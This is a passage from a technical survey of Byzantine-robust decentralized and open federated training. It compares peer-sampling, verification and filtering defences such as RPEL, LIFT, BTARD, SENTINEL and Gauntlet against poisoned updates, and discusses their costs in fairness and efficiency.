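Here h is the number of honest nodes and p is the required confidence. The condition has the same form as FedRo's formula for the best order of error, but with Th draws instead of T. For a fixed share of attackers, s grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, n. The network therefore exchanges on the order of n log n models per round, compared with n² if every node sends its model to every other.

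The condition can require more peers than a small network has. With 100 nodes, ten of them malicious, 200 rounds and a confidence of 0.9, the maximum is 30 and the logarithm is about 13.5. The condition then requires 407 peers, but a node has only 99. The requirement is so high partly because the condition also limits the effective adversarial fraction to a constant multiple of the true share. Ensuring only an honest majority would never require more than 20 peers, because ten attackers can't supply half of 21 models.

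In practice, El Mrini and colleagues choose s by simulation. For each candidate value, they randomly draw the number of attackers for every honest node in every round and record the highest. They repeat this five or ten times and take the highest overall as b̂. The nodes then use the smallest s that keeps the effective adversarial fraction within the chosen limit.

Five repetitions are too few to measure a small risk. If a setting fails in one training run out of ten, five simulations have a 59% chance of showing no failure. The risk can be calculated without simulation, although El Mrini and colleagues say that a more precise method would also need it because the cumulative distribution has no easy closed form. This distribution is a sum of at most s + 1 terms, which a computer can add up immediately. Raising that sum to the power of the number of draws gives the probability that no draw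 exceeds b̂.

With 15 peers and ten attackers, this calculation gives the 2.6% risk mentioned earlier. El Mrini and colleagues report that robust rules fail with more than ten attackers, but an eleventh attacker raises the risk of a captured draw to only about 8.5%.

They also simulated the draws in a network of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious. Over 200 rounds, pulling from 30 peers was enough for an honest majority in every draw. The calculated chance of at least one draw without an honest majority is about 6%, but one such draw would affect only one of the 90,000 honest nodes for one round. The nodes would transfer three million models per round, compared with about ten billion if every node sent its model to every other node. According to El Mrini and colleagues, a fixed network would need more than 20,000 neighbours per node.

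### RPEL on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mrini and colleagues trained small image networks in three main settings:

| Dataset | Nodes | Malicious | Peers per draw (s) | b̂ | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 0.44 |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.43 |

Training lasted 200 rounds on MNIST, where the nodes' data differed more, and 2,000 on CIFAR-10. Before sending a model to an honest node, the attackers could see all the honest models that node had received. They reversed the sign of their updates, opposed the honest average, or made a small shift that stayed within the spread of the honest models. The honest nodes used nearest neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean.

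On MNIST, RPEL reached very high accuracy under all three attacks in both settings. On CIFAR-10, it reached close to 75%, and pulling from all 19 other nodes did no better. When each node pulls from six peers, a round takes 120 model transfers instead of 380. In a further test with three training steps per round instead of one, the nodes reached 75% much sooner.

Only the MNIST test with 100 nodes depended on which neighbours each node drew at random. In the other two settings, the attackers could never supply more than six of 16 models and three of seven, respectively. Those two tests show that the robust rule can withstand a large minority of attackers, but they don't show that random draws prevent attackers from forming a majority.

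The convergence proof doesn't cover any of the three settings, so only the tests support the good results. The proof requires a robust rule with κ below 1/6. The lower limit on κ from *Fixing by Mixing* means that no rule can achieve this unless the effective adversarial fraction is below 1/8. For the fractions in the table, κ is at least 1.5.

El Mrini and colleagues add that RPEL can withstand attackers that change identity from one round to the next. The calculation for the draws still holds in that case, but the theorem assumes the same nodes stay honest. A node that recovers from an attack would also restart with a corrupted model and momentum.

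In another comparison, RPEL was more accurate than three methods for fixed networks, which were tested on random networks with the same amount of communication. Its advantage was larger when nodes had few links, and it was consistently better for the least accurate honest node. One would expect this if fixed links leave a few nodes with many malicious neighbours.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because the random networks may not be as well connected as the methods' proofs require. These methods are also designed for networks where most nodes can't reach each other directly, while RPEL assumes that any node can contact any other at the same cost. On the other hand, the attackers were placed at random, and better-placed ones would probably have done more damage on the fixed networks.

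### Finding random peers without a full list

RPEL's calculations require every node to draw uniformly from a true list of members. In a large open network, nobody may have such a list. Nodes learn addresses from each other, and each keeps a short list of contacts and regularly exchanges entries with them. Malicious nodes can take advantage of this by constantly repeating their own addresses. (If one party can register many identities, even a complete list doesn't help.)

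Suppose that 10% of nodes are malicious but their addresses make up half of those that a node receives. If the node picks at random from these addresses, half its peers will be malicious on average, and increasing s won't lower that share.

Secure peer sampling protocols try to get a fair sample from such a biased supply. An early example is Brahms (Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues, 2008). It uses a technique called min-wise independent permutations to draw its sample from all the addresses a node has received (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026, *LIFT*).

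The node assigns each place in its sample a random function that turns every address into a number, and the place goes to the address with the lowest number so far. An address gives the same number every time it arrives, so repetition doesn't help an attacker. Once every address has arrived at least once, each is equally likely to have the lowest number. Attackers with 10% of the addresses then get about 10% of the places.

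This works only if the honest addresses reach the node, so attackers must not be able to cut it off from the rest of the network. It also doesn't directly provide the new draws that RPEL needs. A place's occupant stops changing once the place has received every address, so the node would keep the same neighbours. To draw again, the node has to choose a new function and receive the addresses once more. How often it can change neighbours therefore depends on how quickly addresses spread.

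Legheraba and colleagues list several later designs. Basalt uses a ranking function to decide which addresses to keep. SecureCyclon lets nodes detect and blacklist peers that violate the sampling protocol, and AUPE relies on trusted nodes, such as those with secure hardware, to track how addresses spread. Belal, Maouche and colleagues introduced GRANITE, a framework for training over changing links, in 2025. Its sampling method is intended for networks where attackers also send poisoned models.

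### Hubs and the LIFT protocol

Other designs create a few well-connected nodes, called hubs, because information spreads faster through them than through random links. In the Elevator protocol, each node collects its neighbours' contact lists and counts how often each address appears. It keeps the most frequent addresses as hubs and fills the rest of its list with random addresses. Within about four cycles, all nodes have the same hubs.

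*HEAL* (Legheraba, Galkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses such hubs to combine models. Each ordinary node sends its model to one or more hubs, which average the models they receive, exchange the averages and return a global model. With 100 nodes and five hubs, HEAL reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 91% for methods based on random exchanges. But HEAL assumes that all nodes are honest. Its hubs use plain averages, so a single malicious hub could distort the global model by any amount.

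The study of LIFT measured how easily attackers become hubs in Elevator, using simulations with 1,000 nodes, ten hubs and contact lists of 20 addresses. When 5% of nodes were malicious but acted separately, they held an average of 0.95 hub positions out of ten. When they coordinated and listed only each other as contacts, they took all ten. Coordinated attackers began to dominate at about 2% of nodes, or 20 attackers, which is just enough to fill a contact list.

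LIFT adds a one-time replacement of the hubs. After 100 cycles, all honest nodes sort the addresses of the current hubs and use them as the seed for the same random number generator. They all get the same sequence of numbers, and therefore the same new hubs, without exchanging any messages. Elevator then continues as before. The table gives average results over 100 simulations:

| Malicious share of nodes | Malicious hubs | All hubs | Malicious share of hubs |
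|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34 | 9.58 | 4% |
| 10% | 3.19 | 7.82 | 41% |
| 15% | 4.21 | 6.71 | 63% |

The replacement worked well when 5% of nodes were malicious. At higher shares, it removed most malicious hubs at first, but the attackers gradually returned because their false contact lists still worked. Legheraba and colleagues describe LIFT as robust with up to 10% malicious nodes, and consider the result at that level acceptable because most hubs are honest. For a system such as HEAL, however, it would be a failure if an attacker controlled two in five hubs.

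The seed is another weakness, because attackers who hold all ten hub positions before the replacement determine it and can calculate the new hubs in advance. The paper's abstract describes a cryptographically secure random number generator, but in the main text the nodes use Java's default one. Neither generator would help against attackers who know and can influence the seed.

LIFT also can't provide the random peers that RPEL needs, because it gives all nodes the same few hubs. Its replacement step picks new hubs by number from the whole network, so every node must already have a complete and unchanging list of members. Nodes could draw random peers directly from that list.

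### Choosing neighbours by similarity or trust

When nodes hold different data, a node can learn much more from some peers than from others, so several designs let nodes choose their neighbours instead of drawing them at random. Attackers can try to exploit this by appearing to be the most useful peers.

*Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant, 2026) proposes Morph, a method in which nodes prefer peers whose models differ most from their own. A node measures similarity by the angle between two models' parameters, layer by layer. It uses other nodes' reports to estimate its similarity to a peer it has not yet heard from. If its similarity to node A is 0.9, and A reports a similarity of 0.8 to node B, the node estimates its similarity to B as 0.72.

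If every node followed only this preference, the network could split into separate clusters. Each node therefore adds some random peers. In simulations with up to 2,000 nodes, two random peers per node were enough to keep the network connected. Cox and colleagues measured an accuracy 1.12 times that of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, and 1.08 times that of Epidemic Learning on FEMNIST.

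Morph's experiments include no attackers, and its selection rule would favour them. The probability of choosing a peer is proportional to e^(−500 × similarity), so a peer whose similarity is lower by 0.01 is about 148 times as likely to be chosen. A model filled with random numbers resembles no honest model, so it would be among the first choices of every node that knew about it. Morph would then include it in a plain average. Attackers could also report false similarities to promote their accomplices. The random peers keep the network connected, but they don't limit the harm done by the peers that nodes choose.

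DMTT, the system proposed in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, makes the opposite choice and prefers peers whose models work well on a node's own data. It is designed for mobile devices that can reach different neighbours as they move. A device learns about links elsewhere in the network from signed reports, and DMTT protects it against false ones in three steps:

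1. The device gives each report a weight, which is higher if it trusts the sender and if the report has passed through fewer devices.
2. It accepts a new link only if enough of the total weight supports it and the support comes from several separate witnesses.
3. It raises its trust in senders whose reports prove correct and lowers it when they prove false.

The device then scores the peers within reach by how well their models suit its data, how far it trusts their reports, and how reliable and resource-intensive the connection is. It combines its own model with those of up to five peers. It excludes peers whose trust is below 0.25 and those whose models do much worse than its own on its data or have more than five times its own model's total length.

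The tests used 100 simulated devices that learned to recognise human activities from sensor data, with 10% to 80% of them malicious. On the UCI HAR dataset, DMTT kept average accuracy on the honest devices at or above 86.2% at every level of attack, while plain averaging never exceeded 22%. With 40% to 60% malicious devices on this dataset, DMTT reached 88.0% to 90.7%, compared with about 92% for devices that trained alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that DMTT always matches or beats training alone. On PAMAP2, a harder dataset, DMTT beat training alone at every level.

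The attackers' false reports in these tests were easy to detect. Each malicious device reported links only with its accomplices, so an honest device that had just exchanged messages with it could see that its own name was missing. The check therefore caught the false reports every round. With 30% malicious devices, average trust fell to 0.012 for the malicious devices and reached 0.986 for the honest ones. The attackers also added so much random noise to their models that the size limit alone would probably have excluded them.

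A device that alternates between true and false reports could keep more trust than one that lies consistently. With the published settings, its trust would settle at about 0.5, twice the required minimum. The paper argues that such a device will have little influence because its reliability remains uncertain, but its uncertainty would be only about 0.15, and the penalty starts at 0.3. The device could therefore remain a trusted source of false reports indefinitely, though its model would still have to pass the checks on accuracy and size.

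## Checking work at random in open training runs

When the data behind an update is private, a defence can rely only on comparisons with other updates or on the sender's record. Open training runs, in which strangers pool their computers to train a model on public data, do not have this limitation, because any participant can repeat another's calculation and compare the results.

The participants in an open training run, usually called peers, contribute computing power instead of data, as volunteers do for scientific projects such as Folding@home. In a fully open run, nobody screens them. Repeating every calculation to check it would use half the computing power, so these runs need a way to catch attackers with far fewer checks.

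### How BTARD checks a gradient

The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues is called BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce). Every peer can read the whole dataset, and a public random seed determines which examples it must use in each round. Each peer therefore has only one correct gradient. A round has five steps:

1. Each peer computes its gradient and cuts it into as many parts as there are peers. It publishes a hash of every part, which commits it to that gradient.
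2. Each peer collects one part from everyone, compares it with the hashes, and combines the versions by centred clipping, which limits how far any of them can pull the result. It publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers produce a joint random number by a commit-and-reveal draw. This number selects one or more checkers and a peer for each to check. It also sets the seeds for the next round.
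4. A checker skips its own next gradient and recomputes the one its target has just submitted. If the hashes don't match, it accuses the target.
5. All peers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the target if the accusation is correct, along with any peer that covered for it, and ban the accuser if it is false.

The draw takes place after the peers have published their hashes, so an attacker must commit to a false gradient before knowing whether anyone will check it.

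A peer could also return a false result for the part it combines in step 2. If x is the combined part, gᵢ is peer i's version of it and τ is the clipping radius, a correct result satisfies

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min{1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖} = 0

Checking this directly would require every peer to download everyone's gradients. Instead, the joint random number also fixes a random direction, and each peer publishes a single number measuring how far its own term points in that direction. These numbers must add up to zero. An accomplice can publish a false number to hide a false result, but a later check of its work can expose both.

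Some offences, such as refusing to send data, leave no proof. A peer that encounters one can have the offender removed, but only by leaving as well. Attackers who misuse this rule therefore lose one attacker for each honest peer they remove. With seven attackers among 16 peers, one such removal lowers the attackers' share from 43.8% to 42.9%. The rule is riskier on unreliable connections, because two honest peers would have to leave if one mistook the other's lost connection for an attack.

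A single check by an honest peer can expose a bias of any size, whereas running totals take longer to reveal a smaller one. However, the check shows only that a peer processed the prescribed data correctly. If someone has planted a backdoor in the public dataset, honest peers will train it into the model and pass every check.

Gorbunov and colleagues proved that attackers have little effect on long training runs. To bring the average squared gradient down to ε², BTARD needs a number of rounds of at most the order of

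LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

Here L measures how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is how far the initial loss lies above its lower limit, and m is the number of checks per round. As before, n is the number of peers, δ is the malicious share and σ² is the gradient noise. Only the last term depends on the attackers. When ε is small enough, the second term is much larger than the last, so the bound is the same as without an attack. The proof assumes that the same peers are malicious throughout, that they are a minority, and that very large gradient errors are rare.

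### One attacker among sixteen

Suppose there are 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and one random check per round. A malicious checker never reports an accomplice, while an honest one always detects a false gradient. The chance that an honest peer checks a given attacker in a given round is

(9/16) · (1/15) = 3.75%

An attacker that cheats in every round therefore lasts about 27 rounds on average. It has an even chance of surviving 18 rounds and a 2% chance of surviving 100. If it cheats in one round out of ten, it lasts about 270 rounds, because a check in an honest round finds nothing, but it still submits only about 27 false gradients.

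These figures assume that the group stays the same. If all seven attackers cheat in every round, each ban leaves fewer peers to choose from, so each remaining attacker is checked more often. The last attacker is banned after 37 rounds on average.

In a larger group, one check per round is too few. With 1,600 peers, 700 of them malicious, an attacker would last about 2,800 rounds. To keep detection as fast as in the small group, the number of checkers has to grow with the number of peers.

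The original BTARD experiments also used 16 peers, seven of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 of 25,000 rounds and then attacked in every round. BTARD usually banned all of them within 150 rounds. Their earlier good behaviour didn't protect them, though it might have in a reputation system.

With strong clipping and one checker, accuracy recovered after five of the six types of attack. Recovery from the sixth, a small shift hidden within the normal variation among honest participants' updates, required a second checker, so checking used an eighth of the computing power. The other defences tested, including the coordinate-wise median, failed against most attacks even though they had a trusted server.

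Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines. Some attacks raised the loss considerably before BTARD removed the attackers, but the model recovered in much less time than training from scratch to the same point would have taken. They did not test the hidden shift, the hardest attack in the CIFAR-10 tests, because the attackers would have needed to exchange gradients an extra time in every round. Both models were tiny compared with those in current open runs.

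BTARD can put newcomers on probation to stop banned attackers from returning under new names. A newcomer must compute gradients honestly for many consecutive rounds before its work counts, so an attacker gains nothing from extra names without extra computing power, as with proof of work. If probation lasted 270 rounds, the attacker in the example would have to do about ten rounds of honest work for each false gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic, and it doesn't protect against an attacker with most of the computing power.

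### When a few rounds can ruin the model

BTARD requires every peer to hold the whole model, which is impractical for many peers if the model has billions of parameters. Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of consecutive layers and gives each worker one stage. Workers pass their intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage and send gradients back to the previous one.

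Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SENTINEL* that random checks come too late for pipeline-parallel training, because some attacks do serious damage within a few rounds. In BTARD, clipping limits the damage an attacker can do before being caught. In a pipeline, a false activation goes straight into the next worker's calculation, with no other values to offset it. The objection is therefore much stronger for pipelines than for BTARD, which recovered from attacks that lasted many rounds.

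Their system, developed at Pluralis Research, places trusted verifiers between the stages to monitor every message. For each stage, a verifier keeps a moving average m of the workers' activations:

new m = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · (average activations in this round)

It keeps a similar average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then measures each worker's distance from the average in four ways, including the mean difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It sets limits on either side of the median of recent honest distances, at a multiple of their interquartile range. The multiple starts at 1.5 and adjusts to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.

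The verifier immediately bans a worker that exceeds a limit a hundredfold. For a smaller violation, it adds one to the worker's violation count, and it bans the worker when the count reaches five. It subtracts one after 100 consecutive clean rounds, so an attacker could commit one mild violation every 101 rounds indefinitely. The attacker would gain little, because the verifier replaces the gradients for a flagged batch with its stored average.

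In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They formed 16 stages of eight workers, two of them malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The table shows a selection of results:

| Attack | Attackers caught | Average rounds to a ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
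| Activations set to zero | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 rounds earlier | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 rounds earlier | 100% | 7 | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced by noise within the normal spread | 79% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped | 0% | – | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL works very well against the attacks that would ruin the model, but it completely missed the subtle sign attack, which raised the loss by 0.17. That increases perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty, by about 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm, but their theorem also leaves a lasting error proportional to the detection limit, so a patient attacker that stays below the limit can keep the model away from its best state. BTARD avoids this error because any deviation from the correct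 gradient is proof of cheating.

The results were less consistent in larger tests. With 176 workers and a four-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught every worker that sent old activations, but 62.5% of the workers it flagged were honest.

The method also needs an honest majority in every stage. In their tests, Dolatabadi and colleagues spread the attackers evenly across the stages. If 32 attackers among 128 workers were assigned to the 16 stages at random, they would have an over 80% chance of making up at least half of some stage. The paper's formula for random assignment can't guarantee honest majorities with 99% confidence for this layout, even with a single attacker. An open run would need larger stages or far fewer attackers.

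SENTINEL also requires all workers to be honest during a warm-up of about 1,000 rounds, and it relies on honest workers for the first and last layers. The organisers therefore need some trusted computers of their own, in addition to the verifiers.

### When results don't match exactly

BTARD compares hashes, so a recomputed gradient has to match the original bit for bit. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes the Psyche network for training language models, explains why an exact match is difficult. Two processors of the same type can round numbers differently, and the tiny differences build up over billions of operations. Psyche's nodes also hold slightly different copies of the model and compress their updates before sending them.

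Nous Research therefore proposes accepting a recomputed update if it is similar enough to the original. The proposed check combines three similarity measures because an attacker could defeat any one of them alone, for example by shuffling values. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest nodes to pass, but if it is too loose, attackers can repeatedly add a small bias that stays within it.

Both nodes use the same data, so honest results should differ much less here than under ordinary robust aggregation. The tolerance can therefore be much tighter than the normal spread between batches. Nobody knows how much harm an attacker could do within that tolerance, and Nous Research says this needs to be tested.

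Exact comparison may become easier. Gensyn, which makes tools for running models on untrusted computers, claims that its software produces identical outputs on all supported hardware. However, the software is for running finished models, not for training them.

Other projects avoid recomputing gradients. Gauntlet, the system described by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, measures how useful an update is. If L is the loss on a random sample of data, θ is the model, Δ is the peer's update and β is a small step length, the score is

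L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Peers can use extra data or better settings, which exact recomputation would flag as cheating. Gauntlet scores five random peers in each round and uses the results to update a long-term ranking. To catch peers that copy others, it assigns each peer its own data and tests whether the peer's update improves the model more on that data than on a random sample. Quicker checks on more peers detect late, badly formatted or outdated work. Each failure reduces part of the peer's score by a quarter.

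The 15 highest-ranked peers contribute equally to the next model, which limits each peer's influence. However, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful update can get through before the system lowers its sender's rank. An update that improves the model on ordinary data can also contain a backdoor, which the ranking can miss, as can committees that score updates by accuracy.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) let strangers do only work that is easy to check. They used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths and programming problems. Strangers' computers generated the attempted solutions, and the organisers' machines computed the gradients.

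A worker has to generate its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a validator can process the finished text in a single pass, up to 100 times faster. The worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, and the validator checks these fingerprints against its own calculations. The method tolerates normal differences between processors. Further checks make sure the worker used the assigned problems and didn't cut its answers short.

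Validators check a random selection of the submitted work. If a file fails, the worker who sent it loses money and their place in the run. This deters workers who want to be paid, but an attacker may accept the penalty in order to do harm. Workers also report the rewards for their solutions, which determine what the model learns. The check described for these values tests only whether they are within permitted limits, so it would not reveal a wrong answer marked as correct.

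### Who does the checking

The developers of these systems give the following accounts of their checkers and of their experience with attacks:

| System | Who checks whom | How checkers get the role | Developers' evidence on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Validators score peers' updates | They deposit tokens, and the one with the largest deposit lists the accepted peers | Observations from a live run, and a simulation with a peer that had fallen behind |
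| INTELLECT-2 | Validators check workers' text | The organisers trust them in advance | A statement that the checks reliably detect altered models |
| Psyche | Witnesses confirm that other nodes have delivered their work | A program on a blockchain draws them at random | Practical verification is "still an open problem" |

Psyche is closest to BTARD because it also draws its checkers from the participants. Its witnesses use a Bloom filter, a compact list that can confirm that a result arrived but not that it is correct. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, selected nodes should also recompute each other's training, but there is still no practical way to do this.

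In Gauntlet and INTELLECT-2, participants can't gain control of the checks by being selected at random, but everyone depends on the validators. Gauntlet's main validator has much the same power as a fixed coordinator, because its list determines which updates enter the model. An attacker with enough money could become the main validator. Lidin and colleagues say that several validators could share the task in future versions.

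Gauntlet's payments also discourage Sybil attacks by participants who want to earn money, but not by those who want to damage the model. A peer's payment grows with the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score, so one strong peer usually earns more than several weak ones.

None of this evidence measures how well a live run withstands a deliberate attack. Gauntlet's developers report that giving every update the same size greatly reduced the influence of malicious or faulty peers, but they don't give figures. Their simulation included one peer that was three rounds behind and another that processed twice the normal amount of data. The results show that the ranking can be used to distinguish poor work from good, but not whether it can be used to detect an attacker that tries to look useful.

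*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet in a much larger open run to train a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 different peers contributed during training. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the system accepted 16.9. The developers deliberately kept more peers active than the limit of 20 accepted updates, so the 31% rejection rate does not measure how many attackers the system caught. The model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. This shows that an open run can succeed with the peers that happened to join, but nobody knows how many of them, if any, were malicious.

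## What the defences cost in fairness, efficiency and coordination

Honest participants bear most of the burden of these defences. They check other people's work, wait for votes and handovers, and sometimes lose their place because a filter wrongly flags them as attackers. Whether a defence spreads this burden fairly depends on whether fairness means an equal chance to take part, an equal burden for everyone, or a finished model that works equally well for every group in the data.

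### Equal turns on unequal machines

In the fire-detection system of Argyrou and colleagues, every node gets the same number of turns as coordinator, which places a much heavier burden on a node with a slow link. Each turn ends with a handover of about 14 megabytes. This takes just over a second at 100 megabits per second, but nearly two minutes at one megabit per second, almost four times as long as the training in a round. All the other nodes have to wait until the handover finishes.

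The system's attendance rule spares unreliable nodes this burden by keeping them out of the role. If absences are random, a node that responds 95% of the time is eligible for about 86% of elections, while one that responds 60% of the time is eligible for only 18%. Both can still contribute updates, but if the role brings payment or influence, owners of weak devices will get much less of either.

Payment schemes can also penalise slow devices. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) rewards clients for their contribution, speed and reliability. The server estimates how long a client should take from its declared computing power, then adds a fixed allowance. If the client takes much longer, the server assumes that it lied about its resources. The server would make the same assumption about an honest client with a slow connection.

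### Robust rules that learn only the common classes

Even when participants have equal chances and do equal work, the resulting model may not work for everyone. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this without any attackers, using an unbalanced version of MNIST. Half the images belonged to the first class, a quarter to the second, and so on down to about one in a thousand for the tenth. They shuffled the images, divided them equally among 16 nodes, and had each node compute its gradient from one image at a time.

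In an average round, eight nodes report gradients for the first class, four for the second, and four for the other eight classes together. Gradients from the same class are similar, so the last four look like outliers. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) learned only the two common classes, and their accuracy never exceeded 75%, the share of those classes in the data. The test images had the same imbalance, so this figure overstates how well the models did across classes. If every class counted the same, a model that recognised only two of the ten classes would score 20%.

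Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem, because gradients from rare classes still enter their averages. The trimmed mean's result depends on how much it discards, ranging from a plain average when it discards nothing to the median when it discards as much as possible. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, but advise caution with unbalanced data and language tasks.

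In tests on real hospital data, the median reduced the influence of a hospital whose updates were far from the others', and that hospital wasn't always the smallest. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* compared rules on heart disease records from four hospitals. Without an attacker, the median gave the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, about half of an equal share of influence, but average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% and the worst-served hospital also did better. On images of skin lesions from six centres, the median halved the influence of the largest centre, which held 53% of the images, and balanced accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%.

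Weighting each hospital by the amount of data it holds can fail as a correction, because a weighted median takes the value sent by any hospital with more than half of the total weight. The largest skin-lesion centre had more than half, so it alone determined the model. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average.

A robust rule can also make an attack worse for one hospital while the average hardly changes. In one heart disease test, the attacker stayed within one standard deviation of the honest mean. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points under the median, but only 0.3 under plain averaging. *Fairis* (2026) describes attackers that deliberately make the model less fair while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged. Rules that compare distances between updates do not measure fairness, so the *Fairis* method weights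 updates by a fairness score.

C-PFL, the committee system of Pan and colleagues, addresses unequal model quality across clients by sharing only part of the model. Each client trains the final layers on its own data, which can correct some of the bias in the shared layers. However, the committee consists of the clients with the highest contributions, so clients for which the shared layers work badly may have little influence over which updates those layers receive.

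### Honest participants that filters reject

Some training methods deliberately give more influence to clients for which the model works badly, by multiplying their updates by their loss. A filter can then easily mistake these enlarged updates for an attack. *FUSE* compared three filters under seven attacks, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round. The table shows the results on MNIST, where "badly served" means the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss:

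| Filter | Attackers' updates rejected | Badly served clients' updates rejected | The same, under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which checks size | 61% | 36% | 92% |
| BOBA, which checks the mixture of classes | 37% | 6% | 22% |
| FUSE, which checks both | 96% | 2% | 6% |

FUSE needs a small set of trusted data at the server, with 20 labelled examples per class. It also failed in one test on news articles, where the attackers hid a small shift within the normal spread of updates. It rejected none of the attackers' updates but 68% of those from the badly served clients.

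Overestimating the number of attackers also harms honest clients, because the filter discards their updates to fill its quota. In one MNIST test, FUSE always assumed four attackers while the real number fell from four to none. Accuracy barely changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would not notice that the share of the honest clients' fairness weighting that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

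Madabushi and colleagues counted wrongful removals among 100 clients, ten of which misreported their resources or privacy settings. When all clients had similar data, the system removed all ten liars and no honest clients at every threshold tested. When their data differed, the results depended on the threshold. On census records, the most lenient threshold removed no honest clients but missed 1.4 liars on average. The most lenient threshold that caught every liar also removed about five of the 90 honest clients, and the strictest removed ten. These liars did not poison the model, so the figures may not apply to other attackers.

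Honest clients can also lose reputation when they share a round with attackers. In the system that *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes, the server evaluates each round as a whole. If the model gets worse, everyone who took part loses reputation and becomes less likely to be chosen again. If the server draws ten clients from a pool of 100 that contains five attackers, an honest client at first shares its round with at least one attacker about 39% of the time. Attackers lose reputation faster because every round they join is bad. Honest clients can recover in good rounds, but they get fewer chances to do so once their reputation is low.

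The control runs in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* show how much accuracy can fall when an honest hospital is evicted by mistake. Under the median, leaving out the largest heart disease hospital, in Cleveland, reduced accuracy by 19.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by almost as much, 18.8 points, when Cleveland stayed and attacked. Evicting Cleveland would therefore not have improved accuracy even if it was malicious, and would have lowered it by 19 points if it was honest. This result comes from a group of four hospitals and does not cover backdoors, where removal has other benefits. The loss can be even larger for the excluded hospital's own patients, for whom a model trained without their hospital was 34 points less accurate in the worst of the heart disease tests.

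Defences can limit the harm by reducing the weight of suspicious updates, as FLARE does, instead of rejecting them. Removing this feature was one of the two changes that hurt FLARE's performance most in tests by Younesi and colleagues.

*Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that lets participants reinstate rejected updates. A first filter keeps the updates closest to the others. The participants then test the rejected ones on their own data and vote on them. Approved updates enter a later model, weighted by a system that learns which weights improve accuracy.

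In their MNIST tests, only participants with rare data had images of the digit 0. MultiKrum and FLAME never accepted these participants' updates. The table compares MultiKrum with the best version of the voting system:

| Attack | Rare-data updates kept by MultiKrum | Rare-data updates kept by voting | Malicious updates kept by MultiKrum | Malicious updates kept by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 0% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
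| Small hidden shift | 0% | 76% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Largest shift within the honest spread | 0% | 74% | 17% | 10% |
| Attack tailored to the combining rule | 0% | 64% | 35% | 15% |

Voting kept far more rare data and let through fewer malicious updates. It depends on a majority of voters being honest. Voters must also be able to see other participants' updates, so voting does not suit systems that hide updates through secure aggregation.

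### Messages, computation, extra rounds and waiting

Defences can make training slower because participants send more data, do more computation, need more rounds or spend time waiting. Published measurements rarely separate these costs:

| Defence | Reported cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random client selection in Lotto | Rounds at most 10% longer | Up to 700 clients |
| Committee vote in BEFL | About 92 seconds | 100 nodes, 15 members |
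| Committee handover in Aero | 125 MiB and about three minutes of processor time per member | Designed for up to a billion phones |
| Coordinator handover in the fire-detection system | About 14 MB, no time given | Five nodes |
| Recomputation in BTARD | A sixteenth or an eighth of computing power | 16 peers, one or two checkers |

These figures don't show which defence adds the least overhead, because the systems trained different models on different machines. Comparisons within one system are more reliable. An earlier voting design by Jiang and colleagues took nearly three times as long per round as Krum. In the newer design, voting runs alongside later training rounds, and a round takes about three seconds, only slightly longer than with MultiKrum or plain averaging.

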